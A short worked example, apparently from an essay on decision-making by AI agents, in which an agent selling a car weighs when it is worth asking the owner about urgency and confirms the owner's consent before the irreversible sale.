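The agent still needs to know how much a quick sale is worth to the owner. On Monday the owner has given it no thought, and the agent puts the chance of getting a usable figure at 30 percent. Asking would lose $20 on average, so the agent tells the owner that it will assume they can wait two weeks. On Wednesday a buyer offers $7,100 and wants to collect the car on Friday. The agent forwards the offer and adds that similar cars sell for about $7,700 after a month. Now that the owner has a real choice to make, the chance of a usable answer might be 70 percent, and asking is worth $100.

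The owner says yes. The buyer will wait until Thursday evening, so the agent asks again on Thursday morning and sells the car if the answer is still yes. If the owner hesitates, the agent lets the buyer go and leaves the advertisement up. The next offer may be lower, but the owner can still sell next week and couldn't have got the car back after selling it.
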